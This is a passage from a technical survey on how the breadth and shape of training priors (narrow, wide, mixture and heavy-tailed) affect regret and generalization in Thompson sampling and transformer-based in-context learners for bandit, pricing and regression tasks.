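If the true standard deviation is 1, assuming 2 gives a penalty of 0.32 nats (a nat is the unit of information under natural logarithms), and assuming 0.5 gives 0.81. A standard deviation ten times too large gives 1.8 nats, while one ten times too small gives 47. The penalty for widening grows only with the logarithm of the width because widening just spreads probability more thinly, whereas narrowing removes it from values that occur.

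For ranges, the divergence is finite when the training range is too wide but infinite when it is too narrow. In the friction example, training on 0.1 to 1.0 when the roads lie between 0.6 and 1.0 gives a divergence of 0.81 nats, and swapping the two ranges makes it infinite.

### Does the asymmetry hold up?

These numbers do not prove that narrow priors cause more regret than wide ones, because they are only upper bounds. With two actions, Cai and colleagues' penalty is 0.56 per turn for the doubled standard deviation and 0.90 for the halved one. Regret per turn cannot exceed 1, so both bounds rule out little. Total variation is 0.32 for both errors, and swapping the true and assumed priors never changes it, so the asymmetry comes partly from the choice of measure.

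In a lower-bound example from Cai and colleagues, a safe action succeeds half the time, and a risky action is equally likely to have a success rate of 75% or 25%. The assumed prior, however, gives the 75% version a probability of $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of turns. With one action of each kind and 1,000 turns, the sampler has about a 0.1% chance of ever trying the risky action. In the half of tasks where the risky action is better, the sampler therefore loses about a quarter of a point per turn, so its average regret across all tasks is about 125 points.

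In the reverse case, the risky action is almost always bad but the assumed prior gives it even odds of being good. The sampler tries it about a dozen times over 1,000 turns, loses a quarter of a point each time, and ends with a regret of about 3. The divergence for the risky action is 6.2 nats in the first case and 0.7 in this one, which ranks the two errors correctly but understates the difference in regret.

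This example is consistent with the classical guarantees, under which Thompson sampling recovers from any fixed prior that gives the truth some probability. Cai and colleagues point out that those guarantees hold the problem fixed as the horizon grows, whereas in the worst cases the truth's prior probability shrinks as the horizon grows. If that probability is fixed at one in a million, the sampler finds the good action, but only after about a million turns. Liu and Li also note that earlier guarantees for particular kinds of bandit assume uninformative priors, which leave every action a fair chance of being tried. Such guarantees therefore give little assurance about a model trained on a narrow family.

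Whether a learner recovers from a wrong prior can depend on a sharp threshold. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) studies an algorithm that reuses data from an earlier task, with an allowance for how far each arm's mean may have moved. The two best arms had means of 0.6 and 0.5, and the old data contained 500 samples of each arm. In one test, the old data underestimated the best arm's mean, but the old mean plus the allowance still exceeded 0.5. Regret then grew only logarithmically and stayed below that of a similar algorithm without old data. In another test, the old mean plus the allowance was at most 0.5, so the algorithm chose the second-best arm on almost every turn and regret grew linearly. The damage was smaller when the old data came from a policy that had rarely tried the best arm, because fewer samples supported the wrong estimate.

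Underestimating reward noise can do similar harm. *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021) describes settings where assuming a reward variance just below the true one makes regret grow polynomially instead of logarithmically, although it finds no such fragility when the arms' mean rewards are nearly equal.

If the prior's support excludes the truth, the policy's own actions can make a wrong belief permanent. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses a seller who chooses between two demand curves, both wrong. If true demand at price $a$ is $4.5-a$ and the seller considers only $8-2a$ and $4-2a$, both curves exaggerate the effect of price. The best prices under these curves are 2 and 1, respectively. At a price of 2, the seller sells 2.5 units on average, which is closer to the first curve's prediction of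 4 than to the second's prediction of 0. At a price of 1, the seller sells 3.5 units on average, which is closer to the second curve's prediction of 2 than to the first's prediction of 6.

Each price therefore produces evidence for the curve under which it is the best price. Dai and colleagues prove that in such cases posterior sampling eventually settles on one curve permanently, and early luck influences which one. A seller who settles on the lower price gives up 30% of the revenue available at the higher one. Changing the prior weights of the two curves changes only the odds of this outcome. To remove it, the designer must add curves with other slopes. If the seller's curves instead understate the effect of price, each price can produce evidence against its own curve, and the seller switches between the two indefinitely.

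### When width is expensive

A broad prior's cost fades only if the task is long enough. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) separates the two parts of this cost for posterior sampling when the reward is a linear function of the action. Let $d$ be the number of unknown coefficients, $r$ the greatest length of an action, $\Sigma_0$ the prior covariance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. Apart from constants and logarithms, the regret bound is

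$$d\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}+\sigma d\sqrt{T}$$

The learner pays the first term once, while it explores all the dimensions. The prior's width barely affects the second.

With ten coefficients, $r=\sigma=1$ and a prior standard deviation of 1 for each coefficient, the first term is 32. Doubling the standard deviation adds another 32. This increase is 24% of the original bound for a task of 100 turns, but 3% for one of 10,000. The theorem assumes that the environments are as spread out as the prior, so it does not directly measure how much performance is lost by assuming too much spread. It does show why a long initial search matters less in a long task.

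Even in a long task, though, the total reward lost to a wide prior may keep growing. In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved that Thompson sampling's total regret over $T$ turns, averaged over the prior, is at most $14\sqrt{TK}$ for any correct prior on $K$ arms, and that under some priors every algorithm loses at least $\sqrt{TK}/20$. If the learner instead knows the best arm's mean and a minimum gap to the others, Thompson sampling's total regret stays bounded however long the task runs. A designer who discards such knowledge by broadening the prior may therefore lose more and more reward in total, although the loss per turn shrinks.

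Many tasks are also too short for a learner to recover from a vague prior. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves. A prior that gives the truth a small positive probability is little help to such a site.

In one experiment in *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (2021), the arms' true means had a standard deviation of 0.1 around their centres, and each reward had noise with a standard deviation of 1. Knowing that prior gives as much information as 100 earlier pulls of each arm. The alternative prior also allowed for uncertainty about the centres, so its standard deviation was 0.51 and it gave only as much information as about four pulls. The sampler with the narrow prior had much lower regret, but its advantage shrank when the two widths were closer. *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update* (2021) tested the effect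 of width alone by giving one sampler the correct mean but an overly wide covariance. Methods that learned the covariance from earlier tasks matched or beat that sampler, even though they also had to estimate the mean.

These problems grow with the number of actions. Under a broad prior, many poor actions look worth trying, and a short task can end before the learner has tried them all. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) conjectures that with accurate prior information about each arm, regret could stay near $\sqrt{T}$ however many arms there are. The conjectured bound also contains a term proportional to $T\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the prior's estimates of the arms. Over 10,000 turns, an error of 0.01 would add about 100 points, as much as $\sqrt{T}$, and an error of 0.1 would add about 1,000. Specific prior information helps most when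 there are many actions, but it has to be more accurate as the task gets longer.

*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret bound that grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which measures how uncertain the learner is about which policy is best. If a drug has eight possible doses and each is equally likely to be best, the entropy is 2.08 nats. If one dose has an 80% chance of being best and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.89 nats and the bound is 35% lower.

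The 80% may be on the wrong dose. In *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026) proved a lower bound on regret for a wide class of learners, those that choose the more probable of any two actions at least as often as the other. If the wrong dose succeeds 20 percentage points less often than the right one, such a learner incurs regret of at least 6.0 before it can identify the right dose with 99% confidence. That equals about 30 cycles at the wrong dose. Their simulated treatment lasts 12 cycles, so the patient would finish it before the learner was sure.

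The misplaced confidence of 80% adds only ten cycles to this bound, since the same formula with eight equally likely doses already gives about 20. Raising the confidence to 99% adds ten more. The bound grows with the logarithm of the prior odds, much more slowly than the $1/\sqrt{p}$ rate in Liu and Li. Bayes' rule produces logarithmic growth when every use of the favoured action provides evidence against it. In Liu and Li's worst case, the favoured action gives the same reward under both models, so using it doesn't help tell them apart. A designer worried about a narrow prior should therefore ask whether the policy's preferred action would expose the error.

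Shufaro and colleagues also simulated the dosing of a chemotherapy drug for 10,000 patients. One sampler's prior came from a simplified model of how the body clears the drug, adjusted to a single blood measurement. Over 11 cycles, this sampler's regret was 1.66, compared with 3.07 for a sampler without that information. When they fitted the prior to an unrepresentative part of the population, the first sampler's regret rose to at most 1.83. The moderately wrong specific prior still did much better than the vague one because there were eight doses to choose from and few cycles in which to try them.

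Some designers estimate a prior from earlier tasks and then widen it. *Meta Dynamic Pricing* (2019) does this for a seller who learns from previous pricing experiments. Its proof requires that the ratio of the true prior's density to the assumed prior's density not grow too large. If the true standard deviation is 1, assuming 2 keeps this ratio at or below 2 everywhere, while assuming 0.5 makes it about 13 billion at $t=4$. The simpler version of the algorithm, where the covariance is known and only the mean is estimated, needs no widening. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) extends the method to tasks where actions also affect later situations, and it too widens the prior only when it estimates the covariance.

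## Heavy tails and mixtures as ways to broaden

Widening the friction range from 0.6–1.0 to 0.1–1.0 puts 56% of training episodes on roads that the designer does not expect. Including ice takes far fewer episodes. The designer can keep most episodes on ordinary roads and draw the rest from a broader range, or use a single distribution with tails heavy enough to produce occasional extreme values.

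### What a mixture costs

Let $q$ be the matched prior and $b$ a broad one. For each training episode, the designer draws the environment from $b$ with probability $c$ and from $q$ otherwise, so the training prior is $p(\theta)=(1-c)\,q(\theta)+c\,b(\theta)$. Since $p$ is at least $(1-c)q$ everywhere, its Kullback–Leibler penalty in the expected environments has a simple limit:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\right]\le\ln\frac{1}{1-c}$$

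For $c=0.1$ this is 0.105 nats. Similarly, $p$ is at least $cb$ everywhere, so training on $p$ rather than on $b$ alone adds a penalty of at most $\ln(1/c)$, or 2.3 nats, in environments drawn from $b$.

The same limits apply to an ideal predictor's total loss over a history of any length. In Feder and Urbanke's coin experiment, training on all biases instead of the two expected ones added about 2.29 bits of loss over 256 predictions. If only 10% of the training sequences had used all biases and the rest had used the expected two, an ideal predictor would have lost at most 0.15 extra bits on the expected coins.

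In the friction example, suppose 90% of episodes use the range from 0.6 to 1.0 and 10% use the range from 0.1 to 1.0. About 94% of episodes then take place on expected roads, where the penalty is 0.057 nats, compared with 0.81 for the wide range alone. Slippery roads appear a tenth as often as under the wide range alone, so the penalty there is the full 2.3 nats.

The best share depends on how common the unexpected environments are. If the two components do not overlap and a share $\varepsilon$ of actual use comes from $b$, the average penalty is lowest at $c=\varepsilon$. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ again adds less to the penalty than underestimating it. Choosing 10% when the true share is 1% adds 0.07 nats to the minimum, while choosing 1% when the true share is 10% adds 0.14 nats.

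The earlier problem of estimating $t$ from one noisy measurement shows how a mixture changes behaviour. Suppose 90% of the prior is the matched normal distribution with variance 1, and 10% is a normal distribution with variance 16. After a measurement of 2, the best estimate is 1.07, close to the 1 that the matched prior alone would give. After a measurement of 6, which is very unlikely under the matched component, the best estimate is 5.6, whereas the matched prior alone would give 3.

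The mixture raises the average error in the expected cases only from 0.50 to 0.52, whereas a single normal prior with variance 4 raises it to 0.68. At $t=4$, the mixture reduces the error from 4.25 to about 2.3, a smaller improvement than the single wide prior gives. But the mixture lowers the overall average error once cases with $t=4$ exceed about 1.1% of use, compared with 5.7% for the wide prior.

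These calculations assume the learner can tell which component it is facing. *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?* tested this with transformers trained on equal shares of several function families, and found that having to identify the family from the examples barely hurt performance. Theory predicts a small effect, because an equal mixture of two families adds at most 0.69 nats to an ideal predictor's total loss over the whole history.

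### Heavier tails at equal variance

A Student-t distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with different widths, so a heavy-tailed prior broadens the training distribution much as adding a separate broad component does. Azizian and Hasan analyse this kind of prior for models that predict the next item in a sequence. They divide the model's error into task selection, which is the error in identifying the task from its context, and generalization, which is the error from having trained on a limited number of tasks.

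Their task-selection theorem concerns the ideal Bayesian predictor. Let $\theta^*$ be the true task, $T$ the number of observations and $p$ the training prior. If $\theta$ is a draw from the posterior, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_\rho(\theta\,\|\,\theta^*)\right]\le\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\ln\left(1/p(\theta^*)\right)}{T}+O\!\left(\frac{\ln T}{T}\right)$$

Here $D_\rho$ is the Rényi divergence per observation, which measures how much the data from the two tasks differ. The order $\rho$ can be any number between 0 and 1. In linear regression, this divergence controls the squared prediction error.

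The logarithm comes from the prior probability of the set of tasks that are almost indistinguishable from the true one. The width of this set shrinks roughly as $1/T$ in each of the task's $d$ dimensions, so its prior probability is about $p(\theta^*)\,T^{-d}$. Taking the logarithm and dividing by $T$ gives the two terms of the bound. If the prior excludes $\theta^*$, the bound has an extra term for the distance to the best substitute the prior includes, and this term usually does not shrink as $T$ grows.

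The table gives $\ln(1/p)$ for three priors with the same variance. The generalized normal distribution has a density proportional to $\exp(-|\theta/\alpha|^\beta)$. It is the ordinary normal distribution at $\beta=2$ and has heavier tails when $\beta$ is smaller.

| Distance from centre, in standard deviations | Normal | Generalized normal, $\beta=1$ | Student-t, $\nu=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
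| 1 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.17 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.59 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 7.42 | 6.97 |
| 8 | 32.92 | 11.66 | 8.80 |

Only the differences between columns matter, because the density depends on the units of $\theta$. At five standard deviations, the Student-t prior's penalty is 6.4 nats smaller than the normal's. Before multiplying by the constant factor, this difference is 0.64 nats per observation after ten observations and 0.064 after a hundred, so heavy tails matter most when the history is short.

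With the same variance, the Student-t density is higher than the normal density within about 0.63 standard deviations of the centre and beyond about 2.78, and lower in between. It puts 65% of training tasks in the central region, compared with 47% for the normal. The heavy-tailed prior therefore samples extreme tasks more often and moderately unusual ones less often.

### Why heavy tails need more training tasks

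Azizian and Hasan's other theorem limits the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its average loss on new tasks from the same prior. For $N$ training tasks and a small probability $\delta$ that the bound fails, the difference is at most of order

$$\delta^{-1/q}\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}}\;L_T\left(1+T\,B_T+\sqrt{T}\,A_T\right)$$

$L_T$ measures how strongly the model's outputs depend on any one past observation, $A_T$ how strongly the task affects the data, and $B_T$ how strongly early observations affect later ones. The tails affect the result through $q$, the highest power of $\|\theta\|$ whose average the proof requires to be finite. For a Student-t distribution, Azizian and Hasan set $q$ to $\nu-1$, rounded down, which gives 2 for $\nu=3$ and 9 for $\nu=10$. When $\delta$ is at least $Ne^{-q}$, a milder factor of $(\ln 1/\delta)^{3/2}$ replaces $\delta^{-1/q}$.

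Suppose a designer with at least a hundred training tasks wants the bound to fail once in 10,000 training runs instead of once in 100. With $\nu=3$, the bound becomes ten times larger, and restoring its old value takes a hundred times as many tasks. With $\nu=10$, it becomes only 1.7 times larger, and fewer than three times as many tasks are enough. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ in both cases, so more tasks eventually overcome the disadvantage of heavy tails.

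Heavy tails also have an advantage when the number of training tasks is finite. If the true task lies far from the centre of the prior, the model's error depends on how close the nearest training task is. For one-dimensional Student-t priors, Azizian and Hasan estimate that this error is of order $|\theta^*|^{2\nu+2}/N^2$. Keeping the error constant when the distance doubles therefore requires 16 times as many training tasks with $\nu=3$, but about 2,000 times as many with the lighter tails of $\nu=10$. Whether heavy tails help overall depends on whether the designer cares more about distant tasks or about average performance under the training prior.

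### Experiments on tail shape

In their main experiments, Azizian and Hasan gave every training prior a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each dimension, so the comparison tests the shape of the tails, not the width. They drew the test tasks from a normal distribution with variance 1 and shifted its mean by the same amount in every dimension. With no shift, the normal prior matched the test distribution.

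In the linear regression tests, each task had eight coefficients, the model received up to 64 examples, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. The networks trained for 500,000 steps, with new tasks at every step. The Student-t priors had $\nu=3$, 5 or 10. The normal prior gave the lowest error at small shifts, and the heavier-tailed priors did better at larger ones.

The task-selection bound suggests roughly where the curves for $\nu=3$ and the normal prior should cross. For a single parameter, the average of $\ln(1/p)$ over the test distribution is lower under the normal prior until the shift reaches about 2.2 standard deviations. The heavy-tailed prior is worse by 0.10 nats with no shift and by 0.23 nats at a shift of one standard deviation, so by this measure heavy tails are a greater disadvantage under a mild shift than under none.

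But the bound probably doesn't explain most of the transformers' errors at large shifts. By the end of a history, an exact Bayesian predictor with the normal prior would pull its estimated coefficients towards zero by only about 0.4%. This predictor is a form of ridge regression, and Azizian and Hasan's ridge regression baseline had the same error at every shift. As the shift increased, the transformers' errors grew and longer histories helped them less. Liu and colleagues found that networks can depart from Bayes' rule on tasks that are rare in training. Heavy tails put more of those tasks into training.

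Occasional extreme tasks may not be enough to teach a network to extrapolate, however. When Azizian and Hasan varied the variance of a normal prior, larger variances increased the error without a shift and did not change it under a shift. The shape parameter of the generalized normal priors also had only a modest effect in linear regression. Yet values beyond 4 make up about 0.5% of a normal distribution with variance 2 and 0.35% of the generalized normal with $\beta=1$ and variance 1, not far below the 0.6% for the Student-t distribution with $\nu=3$. The distributions differ more clearly beyond 8, where the Student-t has 0.08% of its values and the other two have almost none. Training on those very distant tasks may have taught the networks to extrapolate.

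Width and direction can matter in other settings. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact error formula for a simplified transformer on high-dimensional linear regression. The formula allows any mismatch between the covariances of the training and test tasks. Azizian and Hasan held covariance constant in most of their comparisons.

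The next tests used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, random paths that keep drifting back towards a long-run mean. The model saw up to 32 points of an eight-dimensional path and predicted the next one. The trade-off was weaker in these tests, as heavy-tailed priors stayed competitive without a shift and did better with one. Each task had eight long-run means and one number that set the drift speed, but a formula kept the speed between 0.3 and 0.5 however extreme that number was. The heavy tails therefore produced unusual means but no unusual speeds.

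Azizian and Hasan also tried to obtain the benefit by giving rarer training tasks more weight in the loss, so that the weighted tasks were spread roughly evenly over the observed range. This helped slightly with Student-t priors at large shifts and made practically no difference with generalized normal priors in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck tests. Reweighting can only emphasize extreme tasks that are already in the dataset.

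Heavy tails lost their advantage when training tasks were scarce. With fixed sets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 tasks, lighter-tailed priors did better on the smaller sets. Heavier-tailed priors overtook them under shift only as the number of tasks grew, and the heavier the tails, the more tasks this took. For one parameter with $\nu=3$, a set of 500 tasks contains about three that lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, and a set of 5,000 contains about 31. This problem matters most when a designer has to build or collect each environment, since a simulator that generates a new one for every episode largely avoids it.

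Long memory in the environment also increases the number of tasks needed. In tests on Volterra processes, where the influence of past values fades slowly, Azizian and Hasan cut the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500. Without a shift, the error tripled for the process with the longest memory and barely changed for the one with the shortest. This matches the role of $B_T$ in the generalization bound.

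### Mixtures over difficulty

Some theorems show that broad training can reduce performance only slightly when the history is long enough. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* studies a training prior that mixes regression tasks of different difficulty, $p=\sum_\alpha\lambda_\alpha p_\alpha$. Each component $p_\alpha$ contains functions of one smoothness level $\alpha$, and smoother functions are easier to learn. The test tasks all have difficulty $\beta$, but their distribution $q$ may differ from the training component $p_\beta$.

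The paper measures this difference by the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(q,p)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}[(q(\theta)/p(\theta))^2]-1$. It is infinite if testing includes tasks that training excludes. In the earlier example, where snow makes up 1% of training and 20% of testing, $\chi^2+1$ is about 4.6, even though the largest probability ratio is 20.

The central bound separates the network's imperfections from the unavoidable cost of learning. Let $R$ be the largest absolute value of the functions, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be the trained network's extra loss on the training distribution compared with the exact Bayesian predictor. The network's average squared error on the test tasks, not counting noise, is at most

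$$4R\sqrt{\left(\chi^2(q,p)+1\right)\mathcal{E}}+2\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[(\text{error of the exact Bayesian predictor})^2\right]$$

The shift multiplies only the network's imperfection, which becomes negligible as the network and its training set grow. A rare mixture component makes the multiplied imperfection harder to keep small, because a component with a 10% share can increase $\chi^2+1$ up to tenfold.

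The exact predictor's squared error after $n$ examples is at most of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Even an estimator given the test distribution cannot achieve a faster rate. With $d=1$, ten times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of 6.3 when $\beta=2$ and by a factor of 7.7 when $\beta=4$. Training on a mixture therefore does not slow learning on easy tasks to the rate of hard ones. A possible explanation comes from the mixture derivation, where identifying a component with share $\lambda_\beta$ adds at most $\ln(1/\lambda_\beta)$ to the total loss. Averaged over $n$ examples, this extra loss falls as $1/n$, faster than the error from learning the function itself.

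The theorem assumes bounded functions, normal noise, and a finite number of difficulty levels, each with a positive share. It allows any fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence, but a higher limit requires a larger network and training set. The optimal rate does not determine how large the error is after a given number of examples. According to the paper, further training of a fixed network may still help if the shift is large or the test tasks fall outside the support.

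In simulations, a 24-layer transformer received 30 examples of functions with five inputs, where each function depended on a single combination of the inputs. The transformer trained on functions of four smoothness levels together. Its test error was lower for smoother functions and changed little when the distribution of functions shifted.

### A prior over priors

Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) ask in *Universal priors* whether one training distribution can work for every possible test distribution. Suppose an insurer has one year of claim counts for $n$ drivers and wants to estimate each driver's underlying claim rate. The rates come from an unknown distribution $G$ between 0 and a known maximum $A$, and each count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the driver's rate. If most drivers have low rates, one driver's high count is probably bad luck, so the other drivers' counts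 help in estimating that driver's rate.

The training procedure invents a new $G$ for every training set. It picks a small number of rates evenly between 0 and $A$, gives them random shares, draws $n$ drivers from the result and simulates their counts. The number of rates grows in proportion to $\ln n/\ln\ln n$. Cannella and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor for this training distribution has an excess squared error of at most

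$$C_A\,\frac{(\ln n)^3}{n\,(\ln\ln n)^2}$$

for every $G$ on that range, where $C_A$ depends on $A$. They measure the excess against an estimator that knows $G$, so the bound limits the in-distribution cost of broad training directly, in squared error. It is within a factor of order $\ln n$ of the best possible worst-case rate.

The guarantee covers smooth distributions of rates, even though the procedure generates only distributions with a few distinct rates, because under Poisson noise a few well-chosen rates can produce nearly the same counts as a smooth distribution. The proof requires the training distribution to give a probability of at least $e^{-E}$ to choices of $G$ whose counts look almost like the true ones. $E$ plays the same role as $\ln(1/c)$ in the simple mixture, and for this procedure it grows only as $(\ln n)^2/\ln\ln n$, far more slowly than the number of drivers.

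Cannella and colleagues also prove that some prior over priors achieves the lowest worst-case excess error possible for any estimator. In this problem, a designer can therefore get the best possible worst-case guarantee just by choosing the right training distribution.

These results assume that the maximum rate and type of noise are known and that the network is close to the ideal predictor. The proof for a finite training set needs a number of simulated datasets that grows faster than any power of $n$ and, ignoring constants, is about 1.7 billion for 512 drivers. Cannella and colleagues nevertheless trained a transformer with $n=512$, $A=50$ and ten rates per training set. On test distributions from two other generators, it outperformed a standard statistical method that fits $G$ anew to each dataset. They expect a more carefully tuned training distribution to do better still.

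Longer test sequences reduced the excess error at first, but the improvement could level off. In theory, a model trained on $n$ observations and tested on $n_{\text{test}}$ gives each observation a weight of $n/n_{\text{test}}$ in Bayes' rule, so the total evidence never counts for more than $n$ observations. The outputs of trained transformers best matched Bayesian inference when it used almost exactly this weight. The theory assumes a transformer that ignores the order of its inputs, but many decision sequence models take order into account.

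### From prediction to action

These theorems and experiments concern prediction, where the model's predictions don't affect the next observation. A policy's observations depend on its actions, so neither the optimal rates for mixtures over difficulty nor the universal guarantee necessarily holds for policies.

A small divergence between priors does not guarantee low regret. For two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues' bound allows up to 0.32 points of regret per turn when the penalty is 0.105 nats.

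The mixture argument does have an exact counterpart for acting. Let $R_q(\pi)$ and $R_b(\pi)$ be a policy's average regret in environments drawn from $q$ and $b$, and suppose training finds the policy $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ with the lowest average regret under the mixture. It must do at least as well there as the matched policy:

$$(1-c)R_q(\pi_{\text{mix}})+cR_b(\pi_{\text{mix}})\le(1-c)R_q(\pi_{\text{matched}})+cR_b(\pi_{\text{matched}})$$

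Rearranging gives $C\le\frac{c}{1-c}\,G$, where $C$ is how much training on the mixture raises in-distribution regret and $G$ is how much it lowers regret in environments from $b$. With $c=0.1$, the increase is at most one ninth of the reduction. If environments from $b$ make up at least a share $c$ of actual use, training on the mixture cannot raise average regret.

A decision-pretrained transformer is trained to imitate the best actions rather than to minimize regret, so this limit does not necessarily apply to it. But a mixture gives a posterior sampler a minimum amount of exploration. In the earlier two-armed example, the sampler with the narrow prior took about 32,000 turns on average to try the doubtful arm. Replacing 10% of that prior with a component whose standard deviation is 2 reduces the average to about 63 turns. The sampler explores sooner only because the broad component gives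 the doubtful arm a real chance of being best. Adding unusual environments that don't make any neglected action more likely to be best would leave its exploration unchanged.

The training loss also matters. Before any evidence arrives, a model trained with squared error moves its action only a tenth of the way towards the broad component's average best action, which may be too little to reveal a rare environment.

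## Tests on bandit, pricing and search tasks

Most experiments on decision sequence models train one model and then change the environments it faces. They show how much that model's performance drops, but not how a model with a broader training prior would have performed. They still show which changes reduce performance, and a few come close to comparing two priors.

### Changes in reward noise

Lee and colleagues trained their decision-pretrained transformer on bandits whose rewards had a noise standard deviation of 0.3. They then tested it for 500 turns on bandits with other noise levels, using 200 test tasks, and it was about as robust to the change as Thompson sampling. It also performed well when they replaced the normally distributed rewards with Bernoulli rewards, which are always 0 or 1. This was true both when it chose its own actions and when it picked an arm using a fixed dataset.

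Suppose one of these shifts doubles the noise standard deviation to 0.6, but a learner still assumes 0.3. If its prior has the variance of the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, it moves its estimate of an arm 48% of the way towards the first reward, when 19% would be right. After 50 pulls, it has moved the estimate 98% of the way towards the average reward, when 92% would be right, so the error in the estimate mostly disappears. But the learner's uncertainty about the arm is by then only about half what it should be, so it may abandon a good arm after a few unlucky rewards. If the noise is lower than the learner assumes, the learner only explores longer than necessary.

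The Bernoulli test is a smaller change from training than it appears. Averaged over means from 0 to 1, Bernoulli rewards have a variance of 0.167, compared with 0.09 in training. This is like raising the noise standard deviation from 0.3 to about 0.41. Rewards of 0 and 1 are also well within the range the transformer saw in training.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar change on a pricing task, training at a noise variance of 0.2 and testing at 0.1 and 0.3. An ideal learner that still assumed 0.2 would give two sales figures the weight of three when the variance was 0.3, and the weight of one when it was 0.1. Errors of this size affect the first few prices most, so steady performance between 0.1 and 0.3 would be weak evidence of robustness.

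Neither test compares two training priors. For that, the experimenters would also have to train a model on a range of noise levels.

### Two families of demand curves

Wang and colleagues also trained transformers on a mixture of pricing tasks, some with linear demand and some with square demand, then tested them on each kind. This training prior is broader than that of a seller who expects only linear demand.

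The seller has to learn the demand curve because the best price depends on it. For example, the best price is 1.5 if demand at price $a$ is $3-a$, but 1 if demand is $(3-a)^2$. Charging 1.5 in the second case loses 16% of the available revenue. A model trained with squared error on equal shares of these two curves would start at 1.25, which loses 2.8% of the revenue if demand is linear and 4.3% if it is quadratic.

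The loss in in-distribution performance would be very brief here. At a price of 1.25, the two demand curves predict sales of 1.75 and 3.06. With a noise variance of 0.2, one sales figure typically gives odds of about 74 to one in favour of the correct curve. This seller is much better off than the earlier one, who charged a price at which both curves predicted the same sales. In a realistic task the coefficients are also unknown, so identifying the curve takes longer.

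Wang and colleagues list three advantages of transformers over structured algorithms such as upper-confidence-bound (UCB) methods, which choose the action with the highest plausible reward, and Thompson sampling. Transformers handle such misspecification better, make better use of prior knowledge in the training data, and act more greedily in short tasks of up to about 50 or 100 turns. A transformer trained on mixed demand could therefore beat an algorithm designed for linear demand for any of these reasons. Isolating the effect of adding the square family would require a comparison with a transformer trained on linear demand alone.

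### A wide range of noise, and more expert actions

Of these bandit experiments, *In-Context Curiosity* (Yang and Chen, 2025) comes closest to having both a narrow and a broad training prior. Yang and Chen created two training datasets of three-armed bandits, with mean rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Each bandit's noise variance was drawn from the range 0.1 to 1.0 in the "ideal" dataset and fixed at 0.1 in the "tricky" one. They tested on 1,000 bandits at each of three variances, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which are all within the ideal dataset's range but higher than the tricky dataset's fixed value.

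Broad training could plausibly help a lot here. A learner trained only on a reward variance of 0.1 moves its estimate 45% of the way towards an arm's first reward, but at a variance of 0.9 it should move only 8% of the way. A learner trained on the whole range can estimate the noise from how much an arm's rewards vary, and react less to each reward when the noise is high.

According to Yang and Chen, the standard decision-pretrained transformer generalized better from the first dataset. But the datasets also differed in how often the histories contained the best action. The collecting policy chose the best arm directly with probability 0.2 in the first dataset and 0.8 in the second, and otherwise chose at random. The second dataset also had longer episodes. Any of these differences could explain the result.

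The difference in expert actions is large enough to matter by itself. The first arm pulled is the best one 47% of the time in the first dataset and 87% of the time in the second. If the same arm appears twice in a row, these probabilities rise to 60% and 99%, even without any information about rewards. A network trained on the second dataset is therefore especially prone to the delusion described earlier, in which a model treats its own choices as evidence about the best arm. High reward noise makes this worse because the rewards then correct the mistake more slowly.

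Lee and colleagues confirmed by experiment that expert actions alone can change what a transformer learns. They kept the same distribution of bandits but trained a second model on histories that favoured the best arm to varying degrees. Given a fixed dataset, the original model chose arms much as Thompson sampling would. The second behaved more like a pessimistic algorithm that avoids arms with little data, and it did better when the test data also came partly from an expert. They also proved that an ideal model does not depend on which rule collected the histories, as long as the rules can produce the same histories and choose actions using only the observed history. Neither collecting policy in Yang and Chen meets this condition, because both use knowledge of which arm is best.

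Two more datasets would separate the effects of noise range and expert share, one with varied noise and many expert actions, and one with fixed noise and few expert actions. All four datasets would need episodes of the same length.

Yang and Chen were mainly interested in another remedy, which changes the training loss and leaves the prior alone. They added a second network that predicts each arm's mean reward and passes its predictions to the policy. The policy's loss is then

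$$-\log \pi(a^*)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bigl(\hat\mu_a-\mu_a\bigr)^2$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing arm $a$, $a^*$ is the best arm, $\mu_a$ is an arm's true mean, $\hat\mu_a$ is the predicted mean, and $\lambda$ is a weight that they usually set between 100 and 500. The second term rewards the policy for choosing arms whose means the predictor still gets wrong. As the test noise rose, regret increased more slowly with this loss than with the standard one. The benefit was larger with the tricky dataset, and it shrank at the highest noise levels.

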